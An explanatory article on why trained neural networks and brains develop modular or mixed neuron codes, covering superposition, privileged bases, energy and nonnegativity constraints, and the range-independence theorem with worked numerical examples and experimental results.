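# When Trained Networks Develop Modular, Readable Codes and When They Develop Mixed Ones

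## What makes a code modular, mixed or readable

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program, holds information about its input in the joint activity of many neurons. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation, which most closely corresponds to a cell's firing rate in a brain. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector. The layer's code is the rule that assigns a vector to each input.

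Some neurons respond to one recognizable feature. Cells in the visual cortex fire for edges at one orientation, and InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, contains neurons that respond to curves. Many other neurons respond to a mix of unrelated features. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues asked why both kinds appear in brains and artificial networks (*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, 2024). Possible causes now under study include the sign of activity and the energy it uses, the range of the data, the demands of the task, the number of neurons, the course of training and the sparsity of connections.

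Researchers describe what a neuron represents in terms of sources or features. A source variable, or source, is one of the quantities from which the data or the task is built, such as the position or colour of an object. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any single neuron stands for it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found "feature" hard to define and offered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a property as a feature only if its strength in the activations predicts that the property is present and changing that strength changes the network's behaviour to match.

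### Two variables in two neurons

Suppose a network receives pictures of a single dot. The dot has a horizontal position s₁, running from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and a brightness s₂, running from −1 (dark) to 1 (bright). A layer with two neurons could carry one variable in each:

z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = s₂

Now rotate this code by 45 degrees, so that each neuron carries an equal share of both variables:

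z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

A dot at position 0.6 with brightness −0.2 gives the activations (0.6, −0.2) in the first code and about (0.57, 0.28) in the second. Someone who records only the first neuron of the rotated code and reads 0.57 cannot tell where the dot is, because a dot at position 0.8 with brightness 0 would produce the same reading, and so would one at position 0 with brightness −0.8. A later layer that reads both neurons can recover both values, because s₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and s₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of codes in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to point out that the rotation loses no information.

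The first code is modular, which in Dorrell and colleagues' usage means that each neuron depends on at most one source. The second is mixed, meaning that single neurons depend on several sources at once. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

Mixing is linear if the effect of one variable does not depend on the value of the other, and nonlinear if it does. The rotated code mixes linearly, since raising the brightness by 0.1 lowers z₁ by 0.07 wherever the dot is. A neuron with activation s₁ × s₂ mixes nonlinearly, since extra brightness raises its activation when the dot is on the right and lowers it when the dot is on the left. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a biological example from a navigation task with two cues, one held in memory and one in view. Cells that mixed the two cues were on average about six times as active on one combination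 as on the others, which no sum of separate responses to the cues would produce.

According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the term "mixed selectivity" first described neurons in the prefrontal cortex, and many neuroscientists now use it only for nonlinear mixing because they have found little purely linear mixing in recordings. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, also report that sensory, decision-making and motor areas nearly always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. Linear mixing by rotation preserves the geometry of the responses, whereas a neuron that responds to a product of features adds a dimension, which lets a linear readout draw distinctions it otherwise could not.

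### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more features that look unrelated. The opposite is monosemantic. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that intervening on the neuron's activation must shift behaviour connected with each of those features.

The things a neuron responds to can look unrelated to a human observer even when they are related. A neuron that tracks wind chill becomes more active when the temperature drops or the wind picks up, so someone who didn't know about wind chill would think it represented two separate things. Similarly, a neuron in a language model may respond to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers, and the usual metrics count this as two concepts sharing a neuron. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most of the shared neurons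 in such cases encode the word's form rather than its meaning.

Many polysemantic neurons remain after these corrections. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern across neurons. In the rotated code, position has the direction (1, 1)/√2 and brightness the direction (−1, 1)/√2. These are at right angles, so a readout along one picks up none of the other. Three features cannot all be at right angles in a plane. If they are spread evenly, they sit 120 degrees apart, and a readout along one also picks up minus half of each of the other two. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two of them seldom appear together.

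So both neurons in the rotated code are mixed without any superposition. Superposition forces some neurons to serve several features, but rotation can also do this, so a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition. If a network holds few features and has merely rotated them out of line with its neurons, another rotation can give each feature its own neuron again, which is impossible when there are more features than neurons. A method that assumes a handful of underlying variables may therefore work well in the rotated case but fail to separate the features in superposition.

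The standard tool for studying superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to represent the layer's activations with a few active entries from a large dictionary of features, and to reconstruct the activations from those entries. Each entry has its own direction, and many entries respond to a single recognisable thing even when individual neurons do not. This does not prove that superposition caused the neurons' mixed responses, since Barez and colleagues note that SAEs can also find interpretable features in networks without superposition.

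Neurons can also be polysemantic because the computation itself calls for a mixture. Suppose the network has to output the product of position and brightness. In the rotated code, s₁s₂ = (z₂² − z₁²)/2, so a simple circuit can compute the product from two neurons that carry the sum and the difference, by squaring each and subtracting. An observer who varies only position, then only brightness, will find that both neurons respond to both variables and may suspect that the network has too few neurons, even though it has two for two variables. Arguably the sum and the difference are the natural features for this task, and the observer was testing for the wrong ones.

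A code may also not consist of directions at all. For example, a layer could encode the dot's position as a binary number, with one digit per neuron. The neuron for the last digit would then switch on and off many times as the dot crossed the screen. This scheme is probably too contrived to arise from training, though something like it is conceivable in a network that has to memorise a lot of patternless data. Accident is a more ordinary possibility, since polysemantic neurons appear in small trained models that have neurons to spare. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained model. Superposition probably accounts for a large part, but that is a working hypothesis.

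### Why some axes matter

If the rotated code is as good as the modular one, why would anyone expect training to align the code's axes with individual neurons?

In many layers there is a reason, because most artificial neurons end in a nonlinear function that acts on each activation separately. The simplest is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For the dot from before, it turns the modular code (0.6, −0.2) into (0.6, 0), which loses the brightness. It leaves the rotated code (0.57, 0.28) unchanged, so both variables survive. The two codes are therefore no longer interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from any rotation of them. A privileged basis does not guarantee that features will line up with neurons, but without one there would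 be no reason to look for meaning in single neurons.

Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, contain both situations. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every hidden unit, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The hidden units are the MLP neurons, and the nonlinear function gives them a privileged basis. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single feed-forward block with many, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Each block has its own MLP neurons, so the argument applies inside each.

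In the residual stream, by contrast, a single coordinate should in principle mean no more than any random direction. The stream is a running sum. Each attention part and each MLP takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Every read and every write passes through a matrix, which can be adjusted to compensate for a rotation of the stream. *ARO* (2026) states that, in transformers with a common form of normalisation called RMSNorm, rotating the stream leaves the model's output exactly the same if the same rotation is built into the embeddings, every layer and the output head. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a trained model and found that its loss changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

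In practice, the residual stream sometimes does favour particular coordinates. The same researchers found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They ruled out normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. Models they trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original and showed no such extremes in the stream, so the special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

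They mainly suspected Adam, the rule that most laboratories use to turn errors into weight changes. Adam scales the step for each weight using that weight's past gradients, so it treats the axes as special even where the architecture does not. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a test in which the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. The rotation doesn't change the model that plain stochastic gradient descent produces, but it does change Adam's. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured this effect on a small matrix-fitting problem. A general rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while gradient descent's solution stayed the same to fifteen decimal places. The rotated runs were on average no better or worse, which suggests that Adam's bias toward the axes is real but brings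 no benefit by itself.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) lists three changes that alter a network's neurons but leave its computation intact: rescaling, rotating and reordering them. In brains, the need to save energy prevents arbitrary rescaling, and the fact that firing rates cannot fall below zero prevents arbitrary rotation. The need to keep connections short makes each neuron's position matter. Together, the first two constraints can push a rotated code back towards one variable per neuron.

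### Three levels of separation

Whether a network counts as modular depends on how much the observer may transform its activity. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels, each more permissive than the last. At the first, the observer may only sort neurons into groups, so two functions must occupy separate sets of neurons. At the second, the observer may rotate the activity space, so the functions need only occupy separate subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions in that space, and each direction may involve all the neurons. At the third, the observer may apply any invertible linear map that does not stretch some directions enormously more than others.

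The level at which the dot example passes depends on its code. The table adds a third, skewed code, in which the directions for position and brightness are only 45 degrees apart. Rotation preserves angles, so it cannot separate these directions, but subtraction can.

| Code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | What separates position from brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | s₁ | s₂ | Picking out the right neuron |
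| Rotated | (s₁ − s₂)/√2 | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | Rotating back by 45 degrees |
| Skewed | s₁ | s₁ + s₂ | Subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2 |

The limit on stretching keeps the third level from becoming too easy to pass. The subtraction in the last row stretches some directions only about 2.6 times as much as others. Two directions that nearly coincide would need a far more extreme map to separate them, and it would magnify noise along with the tiny differences between them. Saha and colleagues found that networks that fail at the first level often pass at the second or third.

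### Measuring modularity, and what a readable unit explains

One measure of modularity, from Dorrell and colleagues, computes how much information a neuron's activity gives about each source once all the other sources are known, and then how far the neuron specialises in the source it is most informative about. Conditioning on the other sources is essential because the sources can be correlated. If dots on the right tend to be brighter, a neuron that encodes only position also helps to predict brightness. Once the position is known, the neuron adds nothing about brightness, so the measure correctly counts it as modular. A neuron in the rotated code is informative about each variable even when the other is known.

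The other test is ablation, which means switching off neurons or directions to see what the network can no longer do. The result that matters is a double dissociation, in which removing part A damages function A but spares function B, and removing part B does the reverse. In the modular code, switching off the first neuron loses the position but leaves the brightness exact. In the rotated code, it makes both readouts return 0.2, where the true values were 0.6 and −0.2. Removing the position direction from the rotated code, instead of a neuron, again loses only the position. Saha and colleagues prefer ablation to the more common measure, selectivity, because selectivity shows only that a neuron is active during a function, which is weaker evidence than damage to the function when the neuron is removed.

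Even a unit that passes these tests explains only part of the network. It may be one of several mechanisms for the same behaviour, as Barez and colleagues warn, and the analysis that found it doesn't show how many others there are. Information can also be readable without being used. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a simple readout from a suitable untrained, random network can tell whether any two inputs are both on. Finding such a combination in a trained model with a probe therefore doesn't show that any later layer depends on it. They also cite an experiment in which the inputs that most excited a random direction seemed to form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most excited a trained neuron. An explanation has to connect the unit to what produces it and to what the network does with it.

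Single neurons are still worth studying. Whittington and Dorrell point to grid cells and place cells, two kinds of neuron that are active as an animal moves about. The two populations look much alike when their activity is compressed to a few dimensions, but their individual cells look quite different. That difference led researchers to develop separate models of how each population works and what it is for. In these models, place cells serve memory, and grid cells serve to learn spatial building blocks that carry over to new surroundings.

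## How nonnegative activity and energy costs align variables with neurons

A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and every spike uses energy. In simple networks, these two constraints together make the modular code use less energy than the rotated one, but neither is enough alone.

### Why an energy cost alone leaves the rotation open

The activity energy of a layer is the squared activity of each neuron, averaged over inputs and summed over the layer. For any one input, this is the squared length of the activation vector, which rotation doesn't change. The dot at position 0.6 with brightness −0.2 has an energy of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 in the modular code and 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40 in the rotated code.

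Rotation doesn't change the penalty on the weights either. A later layer that reads the rotated code needs weights rotated to match, and the sum of their squares stays the same. Training that penalises squared activity and squared weights therefore has a circle of equally good solutions, and the variables would line up with the neurons only by chance. Whittington and Dorrell note that this holds only for squared penalties, since other energy penalties change when the code rotates.

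### Two variables at four corners

Suppose the dot appears only at the left or right edge and is either fully dark or fully bright, with all four combinations equally common. Each variable is then always −1 or 1. If neurons can have negative activity, the modular code uses 1 + 1 = 2 units of energy for every combination. In the rotated code, one neuron's activity is √2 or −√2 and the other's is 0, which also uses 2 units.

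If activity cannot be negative, each neuron has to add a constant, its bias, that lifts its lowest value to zero. The modular neurons never go below −1, so a bias of 1 is enough. The rotated neuron (s₁ + s₂)/√2 falls to −√2 when the dot is on the left and dark, and the other rotated neuron falls to −√2 when the dot is on the left and bright, so each needs a bias of √2.

| Dot | Modular activities | Energy | Rotated activities | Energy |
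|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, dark | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| Left, bright | 0, 2 | 4 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |
| Right, dark | 2, 0 | 4 | 2.83, 1.41 | 10 |
| Right, bright | 2, 2 | 8 | 1.41, 2.83 | 10 |
| Average | | 4 | | 6 |

The whole difference comes from the bias. A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Every neuron in the table has a variance of 1 and a mean equal to its bias, so the average squared activity is 1 + 1 = 2 for a modular neuron and 1 + 2 = 3 for a rotated one.

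For a rotation by any angle θ, the same calculation gives a total of 4 + 2|sin 2θ|. This is smallest at 0 degrees, where the code is modular, and largest at 45 degrees. The minimum is a sharp corner, so the pressure towards the axes doesn't fade as the code gets close to them. A rotation of only 5 degrees raises the total to about 4.35.

The mixed neuron uses more energy because both variables can lower its activity at once, so it needs a larger bias to keep that activity nonnegative. If the two variables never lowered it together in the data, a smaller bias would be enough, and Dorrell and colleagues show that mixing can then use less energy than separate neurons.

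### The general result for independent sources

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that the same thing happens with any number of sources and neurons. They assume that the sources are statistically independent, with mean zero, equal variance σ² and extreme values −a and a. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a bias, and it can't be negative. They fix the neurons' total variance at C, because otherwise the code that uses the least energy would keep every neuron silent.

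Write M_jk for the weight of source k in neuron j. Because the sources are independent, all of them can push a neuron down at the same moment, so the bias of neuron j must be at least a times the sum of the absolute weights |M_jk|. Squaring the biases and adding the variance gives the energy:

(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σ |M_jk| |M_jl|

The sum runs over all neurons j and all pairs of different sources k and l. The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if each neuron has a non-zero weight for at most one source, so every lowest-energy code is modular. In the four-corner example, the first term is 4, and the second is 0 for the modular code and 2 for the rotated one.

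A code that devotes all its variance to one source and drops the rest also reaches the minimum in this theorem. A second theorem rules out such codes. Here the network receives only mixtures of the sources and has to reconstruct them exactly through read-out weights whose squares have a fixed sum. Without that limit, the network could halve its activity, double its read-out weights and use a quarter of the energy. If the mixing is a rotation, possibly with an overall change of scale or extra dimensions, the lowest-energy code is again modular, with one source per neuron and at least one neuron for every source.

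Random mixing of a few sources into many observations nearly satisfies that condition. For other kinds of mixing, Whittington and colleagues offer only a partial argument that the lowest-energy code stays modular when the penalty on weights is small. Their theorems also don't limit how many neurons can encode the same source, since four copies of a neuron, each at half its activity, use exactly as much energy as the original.

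### What a pair of rectified neurons can do

The second theorem holds only if each neuron's activity is a linear function of the sources. Whittington and colleagues omitted this assumption from the published version and added it in a correction after Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error. Their counterexample requires only ReLU units.

A network can keep activity nonnegative without a bias by splitting a quantity between two neurons. To represent u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, one neuron carries u when u is positive, the other carries −u when u is negative, and each is otherwise silent. Subtracting the second from the first recovers u. Because at least one of them is always silent, their combined energy use is exactly u². A second pair can represent v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 in the same way. The total energy use is then u² + v², which equals s₁² + s₂², and any other rotation of s₁ and s₂ would give the same total.

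For two sources spread evenly between −1 and 1, this mixed code has an energy of 2/3, half that of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same size. Whittington and colleagues prove that no nonnegative code with read-out weights of that size can have a lower energy. The unmixed version, with one pair for each source, also has an energy of 2/3. The modular code's energy therefore doesn't rise, but it loses its advantage over the mixed code, and the rotation is as undetermined as it was without the sign constraint.

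That weakens the theory for hidden layers of ReLU units, where it would be most useful, because these layers can form such pairs. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks form them or separate their sources anyway.

### Training with and without each constraint

Each constraint has a counterpart in machine learning. Dorrell and colleagues match nonnegative firing with the ReLU and the energy cost of synapses with weight decay, a standard penalty on squared weights. The energy cost of firing corresponds to a penalty on squared activations, which Whittington and colleagues note is less common.

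Their simplest test used six independent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network received a random rotation of these variables and had to output six random weighted sums of them. It had one linear hidden layer of 188 neurons and was trained on 200,000 examples. With penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights, the hidden layer split into separate groups of neurons, one for each variable. Removing any one of the penalties produced mixed neurons. The researchers repeated each variant with five random seeds.

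Deeper networks, with five hidden ReLU layers, separated the variables in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures. Cubing each input meant that the network first had to undo a nonlinear distortion, and in that case the early layers were mixed and only the later ones were modular. This fits the theory, which applies to a layer only once its activity is close to linear in the sources. It also suggests that a network can be readable near its output but not near its input.

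Autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, gave similar results. These networks received 50 numbers generated from six variables and had ten units in their middle layer. Both a linear version and a deep nonlinear one separated the variables only when all the constraints were present. The nonlinear result is more informative because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Whittington and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on Shapes3D, a set of images of simple objects that vary in six known factors. This type of network compresses each image into a few noisy numbers (here ten), and its usual training already penalises large values. The researchers added a ReLU to those numbers and a penalty on the decoder's weights. Strengthening the weight penalty raised scores on a standard measure that is higher when each factor is encoded in a single unit. The scores were generally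 above those of the β-VAE, an established method designed to separate factors. Adding a ReLU to the β-VAE improved its scores too.

Although a ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, the four-corner example suggests that sparsity without nonnegativity doesn't align variables with neurons. The usual sparsity penalty is the sum of absolute activities. If neurons can go negative, this penalty is 2 at every corner for the modular code but only 1.41 for the rotated, mixed code, which has one neuron silent at each corner. Whittington and colleagues tried a range of sparsity penalties on the six-variable task, and none of them separated the variables.

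The same group built a model of navigation in which a layer had to represent an animal's location on a 16-by-16 grid and objects whose positions changed between environments. With a ReLU, two types of neuron appeared. Some resembled grid cells and ignored the objects, while others responded at particular distances and directions from an object, as object-vector cells do in rodents. Without the ReLU, all the neurons were of one type and had shapeless patterns of activity.

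### Networks that learn many tasks

In these experiments, the researchers chose the constraints to obtain modules. Modules were not the goal of a 2019 experiment in which neuroscientists trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. The networks learned 20 tasks familiar from animal research, such as remembering a direction or responding opposite to a cue. In a typical network, the units formed about 15 clusters, each active in its own subset of tasks. Switching off a cluster mainly harmed the tasks it was active in.

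The experimenters then trained 256 networks with different settings. The choice of activation function mattered most. Among the networks that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of those with ReLU or softplus (a smooth ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, had only two, the lowest number the clustering method could return.

We would expect this if the sign of activity matters, but there are complications. Rectified tanh is nonnegative because it cuts off the negative half of the curve, yet it did no better than tanh. No ordinary recurrent network with either function learned all 20 tasks, so the tanh results come only from a gated design, which has extra mechanisms for controlling memory. The number of clusters also changed little across the four strengths of the activity penalty, one of which was zero.

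Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, followed up by training networks on simplified versions of 15 of these tasks, with three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings. They divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus or holding it in memory, and measured how much each unit's activity varied in each period. In networks with nonnegative units, but not in tanh networks, most units varied strongly in a few periods and hardly at all in the rest. Driscoll and colleagues count rectified tanh as nonnegative, so by this measure rectified tanh networks show the pattern expected of nonnegative units.

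They also found that tanh networks group the task periods in much the same way, but the groups don't line up with single units. Saha and colleagues have since recovered the separation in tanh networks by ablating subspaces. The sign constraint may therefore have little effect on whether a network divides its work into parts, though it seems to determine whether those parts coincide with neurons.

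Driscoll and colleagues' explanation is that computations that might interfere with each other need patterns of activity at right angles. Two patterns are at right angles if the products of their activities, neuron by neuron, add up to zero. If activity can be negative, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) meet this condition even though they use the same two neurons. With nonnegative activity, no product can be negative, so every product must be zero and no neuron can be active in both patterns.

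This differs from the argument about biases. The four corners concern variables that are present at the same time, whereas a network performs one task at a time. For that situation, Whittington and colleagues prove separately that if exactly one of several categories is present at a time, the lowest-energy nonnegative code with a fixed budget of read-out weights gives each neuron at most one category. In their test with six categories, a sparsity penalty also worked, unlike in the test with six variables. The right-angle argument needs no explicit activity penalty if something else penalizes interference, which may be why the activity penalty mattered so little in 2019.

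It is less clear why rectified tanh networks formed so few clusters. Saturation may be the cause, since tanh and rectified tanh both level off at high input. But *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that networks with sigmoid units, which also level off but stay positive, behaved much like ReLU networks on two tasks, while tanh networks differed. That comparison concerned the paths activity takes through the network over time, so it is only indirect evidence about clusters.

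### Where the argument stops

The energy argument depends on a neuron's lowest possible activity also being the level that uses the least energy. Tanh has a lower bound of −1 but uses the least energy at 0, so a variable can vary to either side of zero without any bias. The same is true of any activation function that allows substantial negative values, as those in many current language models do.

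The bias argument also requires a penalty on activity. If only the weights are penalized, a large bias adds no penalty and every rotation is penalized equally. Dorrell and colleagues confirm that in their linear version of the problem, the activity penalty alone drives modularity, whatever the strength of the weight penalty. Machine learning routinely uses weight decay but not activity penalties, so an ordinary ReLU network meets only some of the theory's conditions. If its neurons are modular, the bias argument may not be the reason.

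A layer with no function acting on each neuron separately, such as the residual stream of a transformer, has no lower bound on its activity. The energy argument therefore gives no reason to expect its variables to align with single coordinates.

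## How the range of the data decides between separating and mixing

The rotated code needed its large bias only because of dots at the corners, such as those that were both at the left edge and dark. Now suppose the data contains no such dots, only four equally common kinds: medium-brightness dots at the left edge, medium-brightness dots at the right edge, fully dark dots in the centre, and fully bright dots in the centre.

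Both variables still reach −1, so each modular neuron still needs a bias of 1. The rotated neurons never fall below −0.71, so they need only half the bias they had before.

| Dot | Modular activities | Energy | Rotated activities | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, medium | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right, medium | 2, 1 | 5 | 1.41, 1.41 | 4 |
| Centre, dark | 1, 0 | 1 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| Centre, bright | 1, 2 | 5 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |
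| Average | | 3 | | 2 |

Mixing now uses less energy because extreme positions and extreme brightnesses no longer occur together. A dot at the edge always has medium brightness, so position and brightness are no longer independent. They are still uncorrelated, as they were at the four corners, and each still runs from −1 to 1.

### The condition for separate neurons

Dorrell and colleagues proved exactly when separating wins, for any finite dataset. In their network, a layer encodes the sources s as z = W_in s + b_in, and a readout recovers them exactly as s = W_out z + b_out. No activity may be negative, and there are more neurons than sources. Among all codes that meet these conditions, they look for the one with the smallest value of

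⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The first term is the activity energy. The second is the sum of all squared weights, and λ sets how heavily it counts relative to the first.

Write s̄_j for source j with its mean subtracted. If a source falls further below its mean than it rises above it, flip its sign, because a neuron can encode the flipped version with a smaller bias. The best code is then modular if and only if

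(min w·s̄)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ (w_j min s̄_j)²

for every list of weights w that involves at least two sources. The minima run over the dataset, and the sum on the left runs over all pairs of different sources.

The inequality compares one mixed neuron, which carries the weighted sum w·s̄, with a group of separate neurons that carry the same sources at the same weights. As before, a neuron's energy is its variance plus its squared bias. The first term on the left is the squared bias of the mixed neuron, which has to offset the lowest value of the whole sum. The second is the extra variance the mixed neuron has if its sources tend to move together, and it is negative if they tend to cancel. The terms on the right are the squared biases of the separate neurons, each of which only has to offset the lowest value of its own source. The variances of the individual sources are the same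 on both sides, so they drop out.

With equal weights of 1/√2, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1 for the dots without corners, so the inequality fails. With the four corners, the left side is 2 and the right side is still 1, so the inequality holds for these weights.

If the condition fails for even one w, the best code contains some mixing. The theorem doesn't determine how many neurons mix or how strongly, and it describes only the best code, which training may not find.

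### Why the price of weights drops out

The inequality doesn't contain λ, so the strength of the weight penalty doesn't affect which side is larger. We can see why by fixing how strongly the layer encodes each source. The sum of the squared input weights is then the same however the code mixes the sources. The readout for position must respond to position's direction but not to brightness's. If the two directions are at right angles, the readout can lie along position's direction, but if they overlap, it needs an extra component to cancel brightness, which makes its weights larger.

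Separate neurons always give directions at right angles, so no mixed code of the same strength has a lower weight penalty, though a rotated code can have an equal one.

Conversely, suppose the inequality fails for some w. Adding a faint neuron with weights w saves activity energy in proportion to the overlap it creates between directions, while the weight penalty grows only with the square of that overlap. Whatever the value of λ, the saving therefore exceeds the penalty when the overlap is small enough.

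This holds if the sources reach the network separately, or along input directions at right angles. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theorem to sources that arrive already mixed, where the condition again depends on λ. If position and brightness enter along similar directions, one neuron that carries their sum can reproduce most of the input with few weights, so the weight penalty favours mixing them. If they enter along nearly opposite directions, it favours a neuron for their difference. Such overlaps can make a network mix sources it would otherwise separate, or separate sources it would otherwise mix when the range of the data favours one mixture and the weight penalty favours the opposite one. The extended condition is again necessary and sufficient.

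### The ellipse inside the data

Dorrell and colleagues also describe the condition geometrically. For two sources, the matrix F has (min s̄₁)² and (min s̄₂)² on the diagonal and minus the covariance of the sources off the diagonal. The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The convex hull of the data is the outline a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. The best code is modular if the hull encloses the ellipse, and mixed otherwise.

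Both sets of dots have the same F, and their ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The hull of the four corners is a square two units wide, which encloses the circle and touches it only where the axes cross the edges. The hull of the dots without corners is a diamond, and the circle extends past all four of its sides.

Some shapes between the square and the diamond still make the best code fully modular. If dots fill the whole square, we can cut a triangle from each corner, and the best code stays fully modular until the triangles' sides reach almost 0.59, when the cuts touch the circle.

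Correlation changes the shape of the ellipse but not the box around it. If 45% of the dots are at left-dark, 45% at right-bright and 5% at each of the other two corners, the correlation between position and brightness is 0.8. The modular code still has an energy of 4 and the rotated code 6, the same as when all corners were equally common. The ellipse is now long and thin, and the two rare corners lie just beyond its tips. So a code can separate two strongly correlated variables or mix two uncorrelated ones.

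In general, the ellipse reaches exactly as far along each axis as the source's lowest value. If the data includes every corner of the box, the hull covers the box and the ellipse has to fit inside. This condition is called range independence, and it means that the extreme values of the sources can occur together in every combination, however rarely. It guarantees a modular code but isn't necessary for one, as the trimmed square shows. When corners are partly missing, the correlation can determine whether the code is modular or mixed.

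Dorrell and colleagues state this guarantee for sources taken two at a time. With three or more sources, checking pairs isn't enough, because the proof needs every combination of extremes across all the sources to occur. For example, we can add a third variable, equal to position times brightness, to the four-corner dots. Any two of the three variables then show all four combinations of extremes, but only four of the cube's eight corners occur. The neuron s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 1 is active for one dot in four and silent for the others. Its average energy is 4, while three separate neurons use 6.

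The number of corners doubles with each source, so with many sources no dataset could contain them all. The inequality requires much less. For uncorrelated sources that are always −1 or 1, with mean zero, it holds if every weighted sum of two or more of them falls more than one standard deviation below its mean somewhere in the data. The three-variable example fails because the sum of its variables has a standard deviation of 1.73 and never goes below −1.

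The picture can also be misleading for sparse sources. If F has a negative eigenvalue, the points form an unbounded curve instead of an ellipse, and Dorrell and colleagues conclude that the best code must mix. But F also has a negative eigenvalue for two features that are each present in 10% of inputs and occur together in 5%, even though all four combinations appear and the inequality holds for every w. Two separate neurons use 0.2 units of energy on average for these features, and one neuron that adds them uses 0.3. The inequality is therefore the safer test for sparse, correlated features.

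The exact condition applies only when each source is a single number and the penalty is on squared activity. For sources with several dimensions, such as an angle represented as a point on a circle, Dorrell and colleagues prove only that range independence is enough for separation. The same is true for other penalties that grow faster than linearly with activity. If the penalty is the plain sum of activities, they prove only that separating is no worse than mixing.

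### Cutting corners in trained networks

The linear theory predicts that a single data point can determine whether the optimal code is modular or mixed. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset whose hull just enclosed the ellipse and optimised the code. Each neuron aligned with a single source. When they removed one critical point, the new optimum contained mixed neurons.

They also generated many datasets and measured, in each optimised code, the angle between the most mixed neuron's weights and the nearest source axis. The inequalities correctly identified which datasets gave an angle of zero, while a measure of the statistical dependence between the sources did not. Codes also tended to be more mixed when the data violated the inequalities by a larger amount, so the theory is more informative in practice than its yes-or-no form suggests.

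Nonlinear networks are a harder test because the theorem doesn't cover them. In one task, a network received a 9-by-9 image, divided into nine 3-by-3 regions, with a single lit pixel. It had to output the pixel's region ("where") and its place within that region ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. The network had 25 hidden ReLU units, with penalties on squared activity and squared weights. When all 81 combinations were equally common, the hidden units split into one group for "what" and another for "where", but without the constraints they mixed the two.

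The researchers then made the two variables dependent in three ways. First, they deleted combinations from one corner of the 9-by-9 table of "what" against "where". Deleting one combination didn't break the separation, but deleting more did. This agrees with the geometry, since a 9-by-9 grid missing one corner point still has a hull well outside the ellipse. Second, they deleted combinations along the diagonals, from the middle outward. The neurons stayed separate even when the deletions reached all four corners, removing one point from each. Third, they duplicated combinations along a diagonal, which correlates the variables without making any combination impossible. This caused some mixing, but less than corner-cutting did at the same level of statistical dependence.

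In two autoencoders, removing data from the corners of the range mixed the code far more than removing data from the centre or adding correlations that left the corners in place. The first compressed three variables, each with 21 possible values, into six units. The second, a quantised latent autoencoder, used 12,288 rendered images from the Isaac3D dataset, in which six properties of the scene varied. It restricts each of its 12 internal variables to ten possible values and penalises large weights heavily. It has no activity penalty, and the restriction to a few values takes the place of nonnegativity in making the axes special.

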